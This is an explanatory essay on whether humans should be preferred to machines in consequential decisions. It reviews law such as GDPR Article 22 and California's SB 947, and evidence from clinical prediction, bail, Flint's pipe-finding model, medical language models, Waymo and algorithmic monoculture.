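# Should humans always be preferred to machines? Human fallibility and misplaced trust in AI

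## The claim that a human should always decide

Public agencies, employers, hospitals and courts use computers to help decide who gets a benefit, who loses a job and which offender can safely stay in the community. Many people dislike this, and some hold that a human should make such decisions even where a machine would make them better. The most extreme form of this view is the always-human rule, which says that people should prefer a human to a machine in every decision, however accurate each is. Critics reply with the better-decision argument, which says that humans err too and that institutions owe people the better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it. Other writers worry about the opposite mistake of trusting an AI system because it never seems to be wrong or because it seems to care.

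The preference for humans also has support outside philosophy. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq mentions a nurses' union that urged patients to demand human medical judgment. He also cites a Californian judge who warned that technology could not match what judges know from experience, when the state proposed to replace money bail with a risk assessment tool. Huq cites a 2018 survey in which most patients preferred seeing a doctor in person to virtual care, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, since virtual care often means a human doctor on a screen.

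### Algorithms, predictions and errors

An algorithm is a well-defined set of steps for reaching a goal. A rule that refuses a loan to anyone below a certain income is an algorithm, and a clerk could apply it without a computer. Developers build a machine-learning model by giving a program many past cases with known outcomes. The program adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs fit those outcomes well, so nobody writes the rule in advance. The developers then run it on new cases. A language model, such as the kind behind ChatGPT, is a machine-learning model trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It writes an answer by making that prediction over and over, and developers usually train it further so that users find its answers helpful.

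A model can make a prediction, but a decision also depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. Suppose a model puts the probability that a worker has broken a rule at *p*. Dismissing an innocent worker does harm *A*, and keeping a guilty one does harm *B*. The expected harm of dismissal is (1 − *p*) × *A*, and the expected harm of keeping the worker is *p* × *B*, so dismissal does less harm only when *p* is greater than *A* / (*A* + *B*). An employer who thinks dismissing an innocent worker is nine times as bad as keeping a guilty one should therefore dismiss only when *p* is above 90%. The model supplies *p*, but somebody has to make a value judgment about the sizes of *A* and *B*, even if they do so only by picking a cut-off score without giving a reason.

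A "machine decision" usually involves people, who choose the past cases used to train the system, the outcome it predicts and the cut-off. Huq suggests that the dispute over a right to a human decision is better understood as being about when humans take part rather than whether they do.

Predictions can be wrong in two ways. A false positive is an alarm when nothing is wrong, and a false negative is a missed case. The National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives an example of a false positive, in which software reads timecards and flags an employee for chronic absence, but a human who opens the file finds that the employee is on protected leave. If the software had failed to flag someone who was skipping work, that would have been a false negative.

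A single accuracy figure can hide the difference between wrongful accusations and missed offenders. Suppose a manager reviews a thousand workers, wrongly accuses 5 and misses 40 offenders, while a system reviewing the same workers wrongly accuses 15 and misses 10. The system makes 25 errors to the manager's 45, but it wrongly accuses three times as many people. Whether the system is better again depends on *A* and *B*.

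### Versions of the rule

Few people who want a human to decide want this for every decision. Some mean only grave decisions, such as those about liberty, health or livelihood. Others confine the demand to one field. AB 1979, a California law described in PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace the judgment of a licensed professional. Even legislators who are wary of automation leave trivial cases alone, and California's new employment law exempts spam filters and calculators by name. Technical limits narrow the dispute further. Huq thinks machine decisions are feasible mainly where an institution decides many similar cases and has enough past data to predict from. This includes welfare, hiring, bail and sentencing, but excludes much of what courts now settle at trial.

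Supporters also differ over how much weight to give the preference. An absolute rule allows no exceptions. A presumption puts the human first unless someone shows a good enough reason to use the machine, such as a large gain in accuracy or a wait of years for a hearing before a human. As a tie-breaker, the preference applies only where human and machine do equally well, so it doesn't reduce accuracy, though it may take more time and money. The White House took a qualified position in its 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. As the law professor Cary Coglianese recounts in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, the Blueprint called for people to be able to opt out of automated systems for a human alternative, but only "where appropriate".

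The human may decide a case from the start, approve or reject what the machine proposes, or hear an appeal afterwards. Ponce Del Castillo (2026) notes in *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe's Digital Safeguards* that the EU's Platform Work Directive, which covers people who find work through apps, includes human review of decisions that automated systems take or support. Review on appeal is cheaper than having a human decide every case, but its reach is limited because an appeal normally begins with a complaint. People may never complain if they do not know that a machine misjudged them, and they have no reason to if it wrongly favoured them.

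Huq retells a case from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, lost her chance of federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when one conscientious person looked into the result.

### Two reasons for wanting a human

People may defend any of these versions for either of two reasons, and they often give both at once. One is that humans decide better, because they notice unusual circumstances, understand the context and catch the machine's mistakes. The other is that an institution owes people a human decision, even when it is the worse one, because of what it means for a machine to sort and judge them.

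California Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the state's new law on automated firing, seems to object both on principle and because AI makes mistakes, within two sentences. ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026) quotes his statement that "No worker should ever be fired or disciplined by a robo boss." He then said that AI systems have been prone to errors, bias and misjudgments. The word "ever" sounds like a matter of principle, but the complaint about errors would lose its force if the systems improved.

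A simple way to tell the two apart is to ask supporters what would follow if a machine made fewer false positives and fewer false negatives than any available human. Someone who cares about accuracy should then want the machine, but someone who thinks the institution owes people a human decision can accept the finding and still want a human to decide. Only a moral argument about what people are owed could change that person's mind. Much of the public debate gets confused on this point, with one side citing error rates and the other talking about dignity.

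### What one counterexample proves

A single sound counterexample would defeat the claim that a human should always decide, and Huq offers a candidate. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes and went back to human choice, which found them at a far lower rate. If a machine finds more of the dangerous pipes, and nobody suffers an indignity when software picks where to dig, then humans should not be preferred for at least that decision.

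Whether the counterexample is sound depends on the reason behind the rule. The tool's higher hit rate is enough to refute the claim that humans always decide better. It does not by itself refute the claim that people are owed a human decision, because that claim already allows for the machine being more accurate. Flint counts against this second claim too, because the tool judged pipes rather than people. But a resident might answer that the city was choosing whose water to make safe first, and that its officials owed each household an account of that choice.

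Rejecting the universal claim does not show that machines should come first, in general or even usually. We can infer little about sentencing from Flint. The example is also compatible with a presumption in favour of humans, since a presumption allows for exceptions. A critic would have to show that the exceptions are common or that the presumption does more harm than it prevents. Flint also doesn't count against preferring humans as a tie-breaker, because there was no tie in that case.

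Taylor's case likewise refutes the opposite claim, that a machine's output never needs a human check. It does not show how often such checks help, or how often a human reviewer overturns a correct output.

### Where the law stands

Huq considers Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, the most important legal version of this claim so far. In force since May 2018, it gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing", but only where the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR does not cover criminal and security investigations. Article 22 also allows fully automated decisions where a contract makes them necessary, where EU or national law authorises them, or where the person explicitly consents. In the cases of contract and consent, the person can still ask for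 human intervention and contest the result, so they have a right to human review rather than to a human decision. Because the right covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, an organisation can avoid Article 22 by having a person play a real part between the output and the decision. A separate law, the EU AI Act, requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

The European Commission proposed amending Article 22 in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify the EU's digital rules, and the proposal was still under negotiation in late November 2026. Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal of European Digital Rights (EDRi), a campaign group, objected to it. She told Diana Vorniceanu (2026), in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, that if regulators judge necessity by how a company has designed its service, automation becomes lawful simply because the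 business model depends on it.

The member states' governments also seem to have been unconvinced. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early compromise text in the Council of the EU, where those governments negotiate, appeared to drop the change to Article 22. The governments settled their negotiating position on 21 October, as announced in the Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) summarises that position and lists changes on research, sensitive data and cookies, but none to Article 22. Talks with the European Parliament can start only once it has adopted its own position, so the final wording remains open.

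American courts have addressed the question through due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that judges may read a risk score but may not make it "the determinative factor" in deciding whether an offender can safely serve a sentence in the community. Huq takes the holding to require a human in the loop, meaning a person who reviews, approves or can overrule the machine's output. However, the rule is hard to enforce because nobody can observe how much the score influenced a judge.

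California's No Robo Bosses Act (SB 947) is more specific. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), bars employers from relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer who relies on one "primarily" must have a human corroborate the decision, and may not use the output if the reviewer cannot corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employer must then give the employee a written notice with the name or contact details of a human to ask, and the employee can request a description of the data involved. Each violation carries a civil penalty of $500. Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025. According to The National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, that bill would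 have applied to hiring, promotion and job assignments and covered independent contractors.

The Act requires a human reviewer to corroborate a machine's output but lets the reviewer use the same data that produced it, so both the machine and the human can miss an error in the data. The Act requires no corroboration when a supervisor dismisses someone on personal judgment alone, however poor that judgment is.

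### The opposite error

People can also go wrong by trusting a machine too much. A system that answers at once, in fluent and confident prose, can seem never to make mistakes. This impression is illusory infallibility if the system's record does not support it. A chatbot that is patient, remembers a user's troubles and never takes offence may also seem to care about the user's interests. The user may then accept its advice on a medicine or a debt, although neither warmth nor fluency is evidence that the advice is right.

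Someone who thinks a human should always decide and someone who trusts a machine because it sounds fluent would disagree about nearly every case, but both choose whom to believe before checking how often humans and machines get that kind of case right. The alternative is calibrated trust, which means relying on a system as much as its record in that kind of case warrants. A machine may have the better record at finding pipes, and a human at judging whether an absence had a good excuse.

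There is also a practical reason to consider the two errors together. Legislators who require a human to approve a machine's output rely on that human to reject wrong outputs. A reviewer who believes the machine does not err will approve whatever it produces, and the employee will get a notice that truthfully says a human corroborated the decision, even though the review protected nobody. A reviewer who distrusts every machine will reject good outputs along with bad ones, and the extra errors will harm the people in those cases.

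## How often people err, and where machines err less

An institution that wants to rely on humans and machines only as far as their records warrant has to count the errors of both in the same way. Researchers have compared the two since the 1950s, first with simple formulas and more recently with language models and driverless cars. The machines have usually done at least as well as the people. Their apparent advantage depends a good deal on the human baseline, meaning the people researchers compared them with.

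### Bias and noise

Suppose a welfare agency asks several assessors to score the same claimant's disability from 0 to 100, and the correct score is 50. If their scores average 55, the assessors have a bias of 5. Bias in this statistical sense is the average error, and it need not involve prejudice against any group. The scores will also vary, and if their standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) is 12, the assessors have noise of 12. Noise is unwanted variation between judgments of the same case, and it makes the claimant's benefit depend partly on which assessor handles the case.

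Statisticians combine the two by squaring each assessor's error and averaging the squares:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

This holds because each assessor's error can be written as *b* + *d*, where *b* is the group's bias and *d* is how far that assessor departs from the group's average. The squared error is then *b*² + 2*bd* + *d*². Departures above and below the average cancel out, so the middle term averages zero. The average squared error is therefore the bias squared plus the average of *d*², which is the noise squared.

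The assessors therefore score 25 + 144 = 169. If the agency replaced them with a fixed rule that gave this claimant 58 every time, the rule would have a larger bias, 8, but no noise. It would score only 64, so it would err less overall.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman said in Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’* that noise may often be a more severe source of error than bias. He became interested in noise after seeing how much insurance underwriters differed when they judged the same thing, and how unaware they were of the differences. *Noise*, the 2021 book he wrote with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, reports that the insurer's executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the median difference was 55%.

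Rules do not always have the lower error under this formula. An agency can reduce noise by averaging independent scores, which divides noise² by the number of assessors, *n*. Four assessors would score 25 + 36 = 61 and narrowly beat the rule, though at four times the labour. Squaring the errors is also a choice. It gives one error of 10 the same weight as four errors of 5, and it treats overpayment and underpayment as equally bad, though the claimant may disagree. An agency can measure noise by giving several people the same file, but it can't measure bias without knowing the correct answer.

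### Formulas against clinicians

The psychologist Paul Meehl began the systematic comparison of human and statistical predictions in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He gathered about twenty studies in which trained people and a formula had predicted the same things, such as whether a patient would recover or a prisoner would reoffend. The formula could be as simple as a weighted sum of test scores and facts from the person's file. In nearly every study, it predicted at least as well as the trained people did.

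The evidence had grown to 136 studies by the time Grove and Meehl reviewed it in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. They found formulas almost always equal or superior to clinicians, who did clearly better in only eight. In 2000, Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled the results of many studies in a meta-analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, and clinicians in 6% to 16%.

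The people compared with formulas were mostly psychologists, psychiatrists and doctors judging questions of health and behaviour. Meehl had argued for formulas for decades and Grove was his collaborator, but many other researchers had run the underlying studies. The comparisons mainly tested how people combine information. People seem to be good at collecting information and worse at combining several pieces into one judgment, so a formula may still need a person to conduct the interview or notice the symptom.

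The formula's advantage is also smaller than "almost always equal or superior" might suggest. In the median study, the formula was right 73% of the time and the clinicians 68%, according to a 2024 article by Sunstein summarised on the blog Conversable Economist. At those rates, using the formula for a thousand patients would prevent 50 mistakes but still leave 270.

Clinicians often object that they treat individuals, while statistics describe groups. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl answered this in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) with the case of someone who is forced to play Russian roulette once and can choose a revolver with one bullet or one with five. The odds still matter, even though the person plays only once. Meehl accepted a narrower objection. A formula may correctly give a high probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema on Friday, but anyone who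 knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. However, people find such exceptions too often, and override the formula for reasons that turn out not to matter.

Some outcomes are hard for both people and formulas to predict. Sunstein describes a competition in which 160 teams received detailed data on thousands of American families, covering a child's life from birth to age nine, and tried to predict how the child and family would be doing when the child was 15. None of the teams predicted well. For single events, such as whether the child's main carer had lost a job, the best models were only slightly better than chance. The competition didn't compare the models with human judgment, so the result doesn't show that human judgment is better. An agency that acted on such predictions would do badly whether they came from people or models.

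### The parole study

The best-known evidence that judges are inconsistent comes from Israel. *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) examined 1,112 rulings by eight experienced judges on parole boards. Two food breaks divided each day into three sessions. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of each session and almost none by the end. Danziger and colleagues suggested that making one decision after another tires judges, and that tired judges take the easy option of refusing.

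Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied in the same journal that the cases did not come up in random order. The boards tried to finish with one prison before taking a break, and prisoners without lawyers usually came last within each prison. Those prisoners win parole less often, so the success rate would fall before a break even if the judges never tired. Danziger and colleagues answered that the pattern remained when they accounted for legal representation. In 2016 the psychologist Andreas Glöckner proposed that judges may avoid starting a long case just before lunch. Granting parole takes longer than refusing it, so this would leave mostly quick refusals for the end. His simulations suggested that this could produce part of the drop without any fatigue.

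A fall from 65% to nearly zero is too large to confidently attribute to hunger or tiredness. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) make a much weaker claim in *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is ‘Noise.’*, that mood, fatigue and even the weather have "modest but detectable effects" on judges. The parole study also didn't include a machine or measure which rulings were right. It is at most evidence of noise, and doesn't show whether an algorithm would have chosen better.

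### The bail study

Bail allows a more direct test because judges have to predict something that a court can later observe. In New York, the law told them to consider whether a defendant would return to court. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017; journal version 2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a model on several years of New York City cases, using the charge, the criminal record and the defendant's age, and compared it with the city's ordinary judges.

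A court learns whether defendants return to court only if the judge releases them. If the model would have released someone the judge jailed, nobody can know what that person would have done. Researchers could estimate this from the outcomes of released defendants whose files look the same, but the judge may have jailed this person because of something that isn't in the file.

Kleinberg and colleagues avoided part of this problem because New York judges are assigned cases more or less at random, and some judges are stricter than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. Random assignment makes the two sets of defendants alike on average. The researchers let the model choose ten of the lenient judge's 90 to jail, which leaves 80, as many as the strict judge released. They then compare how many in each group missed court. All 90 were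 in fact released, so their outcomes are on record and the researchers don't have to guess what a jailed defendant would have done. By this measure, the model chose better than the strict judges.

This method can test only a model that jails more people than a lenient judge does. To evaluate a policy covering everyone, Kleinberg and colleagues had to estimate some of the missing outcomes. Their simulation suggested that the city could cut missed court dates by about a quarter while jailing the same number of people, or jail about 42% fewer people without increasing missed dates. These figures are less certain than the comparison between judges.

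The model did better partly because the judges misjudged the riskiest defendants. They released nearly half of the 1% of defendants the model ranked riskiest, and more than half of those released failed to appear in court. The researchers also built a second model to predict the judges' decisions, and its predictions led to better outcomes than the judges' actual decisions. This model had learned the judges' general habits without their variations from case to case, which suggests that much of what influenced the judges beyond the case file was noise they mistook for useful information.

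No judge used the model in the study, and judges may care about things other than missed court dates, such as violent crime or racial disparities. Kleinberg and colleagues tested several of these and found gains on them too, but they could not test everything a judge might care about.

### The cost of going back in Flint

Flint, Michigan, abandoned its pipe-finding model in 2018, and figures exist for its digging both with the model and without it. *ActiveRemediation* (Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues, 2018) reports that after lead got into the city's drinking water, state and federal governments directed over $125 million to replacing the pipes that connect homes to the mains. Nobody knew which pipes were dangerous. The city's hand-drawn maps were wrong almost as often as they were right, according to *Getting the Lead Out* (Webb, Abernethy and Schwartz, 2020). Webb, Abernethy and Schwartz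 had helped to build the model, which was trained on property records, home water tests and what crews found when they dug.

In 2017 crews following the model inspected more than 8,000 homes and found that 70% needed new pipes, according to Water Online's *Flint Returns To Machine Learning Solution For Lead Line Replacement* (2019). The head of the programme put the rate well above 80% for the last months of that year in an interview quoted in BlueConduit's *The Atlantic*. The city then hired the engineering firm AECOM, which dropped the model. In 2018 only 15% of digs found a dangerous pipe, according to Webb and colleagues. A news report at the time put the figure at 21% and cited a court filing's claim that the crews would have done better by picking homes at random.

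Plenty of lead remained after the 2017 digs, so a shortage of it doesn't explain the fall in the hit rate. AECOM's crews dug most often in a precinct where the model had put the chance of a dangerous pipe at 14%, and in 417 digs they found practically nothing. They never dug in one precinct where the model had put the chance at 93%. In another, where it had put the chance at 84%, they dug 58 times and hit a dangerous pipe practically every time. After the city returned to the model in 2019, the hit rate rose nearly to its old level.

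Contractors received $5,000 for replacing a pipe and $3,000 for a dig that found nothing to replace. If a share *r* of digs find a pipe to replace, replacing *N* pipes takes *N*/*r* digs and costs 5,000*N* + 3,000*N*(1/*r* − 1). Replacing 100 pipes therefore costs $575,000 when 80% of digs find one and $2.2 million when 15% do.

The reasons for the change were largely political. Crews worked in some wards more than others, and residents complained when the model sent a crew to a neighbour's house but not to theirs. Officials had dismissed these residents when they said something was wrong with the water, so they found it hard to trust an official list that left them out. Mayor Karen Weaver ordered AECOM to check every house on the blocks it selected, and later said she had not wanted to miss anyone. AECOM's project leader told the council that his team was offered only a map of likely areas,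 but Webb and colleagues say the firm had their predictions.

Weaver's position was more reasonable than it looks from the hit rates. Michigan Public (2019) reported that she wanted to excavate every line in the city and prove which homes had dangerous pipes. If a city digs everywhere, a family with a copper pipe still learns that its pipe is safe, and the model affects only the order of the work. But the order determines how long other families keep drinking water from lead pipes. Under a settlement described in NRDC's *Flint Safe Water Case Update*, the city agreed in 2019 to start with up to 5,200 addresses that the model ranked as most likely to have dangerous pipes. By the end of 2020, it had dug at about 26,000 homes and replaced nearly 10,000 lead pipes.

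The main analysis comes from the people who built the model, two of whom later founded a company, BlueConduit, to sell it to other cities. However, the digging records are public, and whether a pipe is lead is a matter of fact. The baseline is a bigger limitation. Crews were working through whole blocks on a mayor's orders, not trying to find as much lead as possible per dig, so the comparison shows only how much worse Flint did by dropping the model for that method. Expert engineers free to choose where to dig might have done much better than those crews.

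### Diagnosis by language models

In medicine, researchers now compare doctors with language models rather than with weighted sums. A Google team led by Tao Tu published *Towards Conversational Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence* in 2025. Actors played patients in 159 scenarios and typed their complaints to either Google's model or one of 20 primary care doctors. The model diagnosed more accurately, and specialists rated its conversations higher on 30 of 32 measures. The doctors had to use text chat, which was unfamiliar to them, and could not see or examine anyone.

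Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft reported a much larger gap in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025). They used 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and required both the AI system and the doctors to ask for each piece of patient history and order each test. Microsoft's system solved 85.5% of the cases in its most accurate setting, while 21 practising generalists averaged 20%. The doctors could not consult search engines, textbooks or colleagues, and the journal had picked the cases for being puzzling. Every patient was also ill, so the test could not measure how often the system would diagnose a disease in a healthy person.

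Both companies were testing their own products. In a preprint they revised in 2025, Peter Brodeur and colleagues, a mainly academic group, tested OpenAI's o1 model on the records of real patients at a Boston emergency department. At triage, when staff know least about the patient, o1 gave the right diagnosis or a very close one in about two-thirds of cases, compared with about half for two experienced physicians who read the same records. The comparison was fairer than Microsoft's, but it still tested diagnosis from notes that other clinicians had written.

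A language model's high score on written medical cases does not show how well people will do when they use it, because patients do not arrive with case notes. In *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public*, Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford (2026) gave medical scenarios to about 1,300 people in Britain. Given the full text, the models alone named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People who had to consult the same models named one less than 35% of the time, no better than a control group using whatever methods they normally would. The control group consisted of other members of the public, not doctors.

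Developers have since replaced all the models in these studies with stronger ones, so the scores probably understate how well current models handle a written case. But a newer model would still need a trial that included healthy patients, physical examinations and doctors with their usual resources.

### Driverless cars

The largest record outside a laboratory comes from driving. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, publishes its own figures, which cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. The company calculates that human drivers would have been in about 58 crashes that seriously injured or killed someone over that distance, while its cars were in about three. Its cars were also in 82% fewer crashes with any injury, a difference of 841 crashes.

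The human baseline includes everyone who drives a passenger vehicle in the same areas, including people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Waymo weights the human figures towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate, because a federal study estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. That adjustment favours Waymo, but without it the reduction in injury crashes would still be roughly 74%.

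The comparison leaves out freeways and does not adjust for time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night. None of the cities gets much snow. Waymo gives no separate figure for deaths because its cars have not driven far enough for a meaningful one. It also has no comparable mileage data for taxi drivers, or for drivers who are sober and paying attention. Remote staff also contribute to the safety record, since the cars can request information from them in unclear situations.

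The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, did its own count of Waymo's crashes. The institute is not wholly independent of Waymo, whose website quotes its chief research officer under the heading "Safety Research Partners", but IIHS researchers sorted the crash reports themselves and kept only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers from 2021 to 2024, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin the rate was 4% higher, based on a small sample.

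These results apply to only one company. Other operators have to report crashes but not mileage, so IIHS could not work out crash rates for them. For example, its data included 50 police-reportable crashes involving cars from Cruise, a rival firm, but nobody outside the company can say whether that was a high number for the distance driven.

### What "better on average" establishes

Results from several unrelated fields count against the claim that humans should always decide because they decide better. The Flint and Waymo results are the hardest to dismiss, because a dangerous pipe or a serious crash is a physical fact that does not depend on an expert's opinion. The bail results rest partly on estimates and the medical results on artificial tests, but the Flint or Waymo results alone would be enough to challenge the claim.

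Average performance is a weaker guide to which people should defer to a machine. Sunstein cites research on bail in which the algorithm outperformed 90% of judges but the best 10% outperformed the algorithm, apparently because they had information about the defendant that the algorithm lacked. A court that could identify its best judges would have a reason to let them decide. But a defendant can't choose the judge, and one blogger, writing in Conversable Economist, says he would prefer the algorithm for someone he loved if he did not know who the judge would be. Similarly, a careful driver may be safer than the average human in Waymo's baseline, but she can't choose the other drivers on the road.

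Averages can also hide a group for whom the human is better. Suppose a machine is right in 90% of ordinary cases and 50% of unusual ones, while a human is right in 80% and 70%. If one case in ten is unusual, the machine is right 86% of the time overall and the human 79%, but a person with an unusual case would be better off with the human. An institution that can recognise unusual cases in advance should send those to a person and the rest to the machine. If it can't, it has to choose one decision-maker for everybody. Choosing the machine would reduce the total number of errors but increase them among unusual cases, perhaps with the same errors wherever the same system is used. The people affected by those errors might reasonably ask why the institution considered only the total.

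## How machine errors differ from human errors

A machine can make fewer mistakes than people and still leave some people worse off. It may repeat the same mistake everywhere it is used, fail on a case unlike any in its training data, or accurately predict something other than what its users need to know.

### One mistake, many victims

Suppose 100,000 people who could repay a loan each apply to five lenders, and the loan officer at each lender wrongly refuses 10% of them. The officers' mistakes are independent, so one officer's wrong refusal doesn't change the chance that another will refuse the same person. The chance that all five refuse someone is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. The officers make 50,000 wrong refusals in total, but on average only one person ends up without a loan.

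Now suppose the lenders replace their officers with one shared model that wrongly refuses only 5% of good applicants. The number of wrong refusals halves to 25,000. But the model gives the same person the same answer each time, so every lender refuses the same 5,000 people, and 5% of good applicants cannot borrow from anyone. Errors like these are called correlated because every decision-maker using the system makes the same ones, so one does not correct another.

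The example overstates the loan officers' advantage, because people's mistakes are not independent either. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with a non-native accent. If 2% of good applicants had an accent that put off every loan officer, at least 2 in 100 would get no loan even without the model. That is still better than 5 in 100, but the gap is far smaller.

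When many decision-makers use the same system, researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop. It arises partly because few organisations can afford to build their own systems, according to *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023).

The most direct evidence comes from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) claims to be the first study to obtain real screening results for the same applicants at several employers. The data included 42 models from the vendor pymetrics that each screened applicants for more than one company, so a rejection at one company meant a rejection at any other that used the same model. To bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, an applicant would have to send 25 applications, rather than the 10 needed if employers decided independently. The paper also examines an earlier study that sent 83,000 applications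 to 108 large American firms. In that study, the share of applicants whom every firm rejected was about what independent decisions would produce.

The comparison between the two datasets is imperfect. The applicants in the earlier study were fictitious and fairly similar on paper, so employers had fewer good reasons to agree on whom to reject. Also, rejection by every employer is not an error if the applicant suits none of the jobs.

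Buying AI systems from different suppliers may not do much to prevent shared errors. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) examines three competing commercial systems each for images, speech and text. All three failed on the same item more often than independent errors would explain. Some of this overlap is unavoidable because some items, such as blurred photographs, are hard for any system and for people too. But shared training data also contributes. In the experiments in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), training on the same data reliably made systems fail the same individuals, although the results were mixed when systems shared an underlying general-purpose model.

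Language models also tend to make the same mistakes as each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to the same multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose among the three wrong options at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If each employer ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer instead ranked them with a language model picked at random from a varied set, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been poor candidates, so their rejections were not necessarily errors.

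### Whether more people lose out

Hedden and Raghavan think critics have exaggerated the danger. If there are two jobs and three candidates, one candidate will be left without a job whether or not the employers share an algorithm. A shared algorithm may change who is left out, but not how many. The lender example avoids this result only by assuming that lenders will fund everyone who passes a fixed standard. If they had a fixed sum to lend, a wrong refusal would free up money for someone else, and the same number of people would go without loans.

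A shared algorithm also has some advantages for applicants. In another simulation by Kim and colleagues, each employer had one job to fill and kept making offers until someone accepted. Applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when all employers used the same algorithm, because the favoured candidates received several offers and could choose. Sharing an algorithm also reduced the disadvantage for people who could send only a few applications. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to find a job with random rankings, but only about twice as likely with a shared algorithm.

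The argument from fixed numbers works for jobs and university places but is weaker for decisions that do not ration anything. If every hospital in a region uses the same diagnostic model and it misses a patient's cancer, no other patient gains a diagnosis as a result, and a second opinion from another of those hospitals repeats the error. Hedden and Raghavan therefore limit their claims and leave medicine and criminal justice to later work.

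Sharing an algorithm can also lower the quality of decisions when the number of places is fixed. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proved that this can happen even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than each firm's own method. Suppose two firms hire one after the other. If they share a ranking, the second firm takes the next name on the same list and relies on any mistakes in it. If the second firm makes its own ranking, it adds new information and may spot someone the first firm undervalued. Each firm may still prefer the shared algorithm because it is more accurate for that firm individually, so both adopt it and together hire worse people. The loss in the model is modest and depends on how accurate the algorithms are. Hedden and Raghavan add that a shared algorithm could avoid the loss by averaging many independent assessments, though collecting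 them would use up much of the saving that made a single algorithm attractive.

### Cases unlike the training data

Paul Meehl's example of a professor with a broken leg shows how a good formula can fail badly on a single case. The formula predicts the professor's Friday cinema trips from his past Fridays. His leg was not broken on any of them, so the records hold no information about how a broken leg affects his trips. A friend who knows what a plaster cast is can work out that he is unlikely to go, even the first time he wears one.

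The failure would barely lower the formula's accuracy. If something like a broken leg happens on one Friday in 500, getting all of those Fridays wrong lowers accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. The developers could add a question about injuries, but the next exception might be something else, such as a power cut at the cinema.

Arithmetic supports Meehl's warning against too many exceptions. Overriding a formula's yes-or-no predictions reduces errors only if more than half of the overridden predictions would have been wrong. A broken leg easily meets this condition, but a hunch that the professor seems tired probably does not.

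A machine can make more errors when conditions differ for everyone, as when it is used in a new hospital. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a model on X-rays from two hospital systems. It did well on new X-rays from those systems but worse on X-rays from a third. Pneumonia was much more common in the images from one of the two original systems, and they found that a model could tell almost perfectly which system an image came from. A model could therefore improve its score by recognising the hospital, which would be useless anywhere else. A doctor who moves to a new hospital may also be slow to adjust, but she doesn't diagnose pneumonia by recognising where an X-ray was taken.

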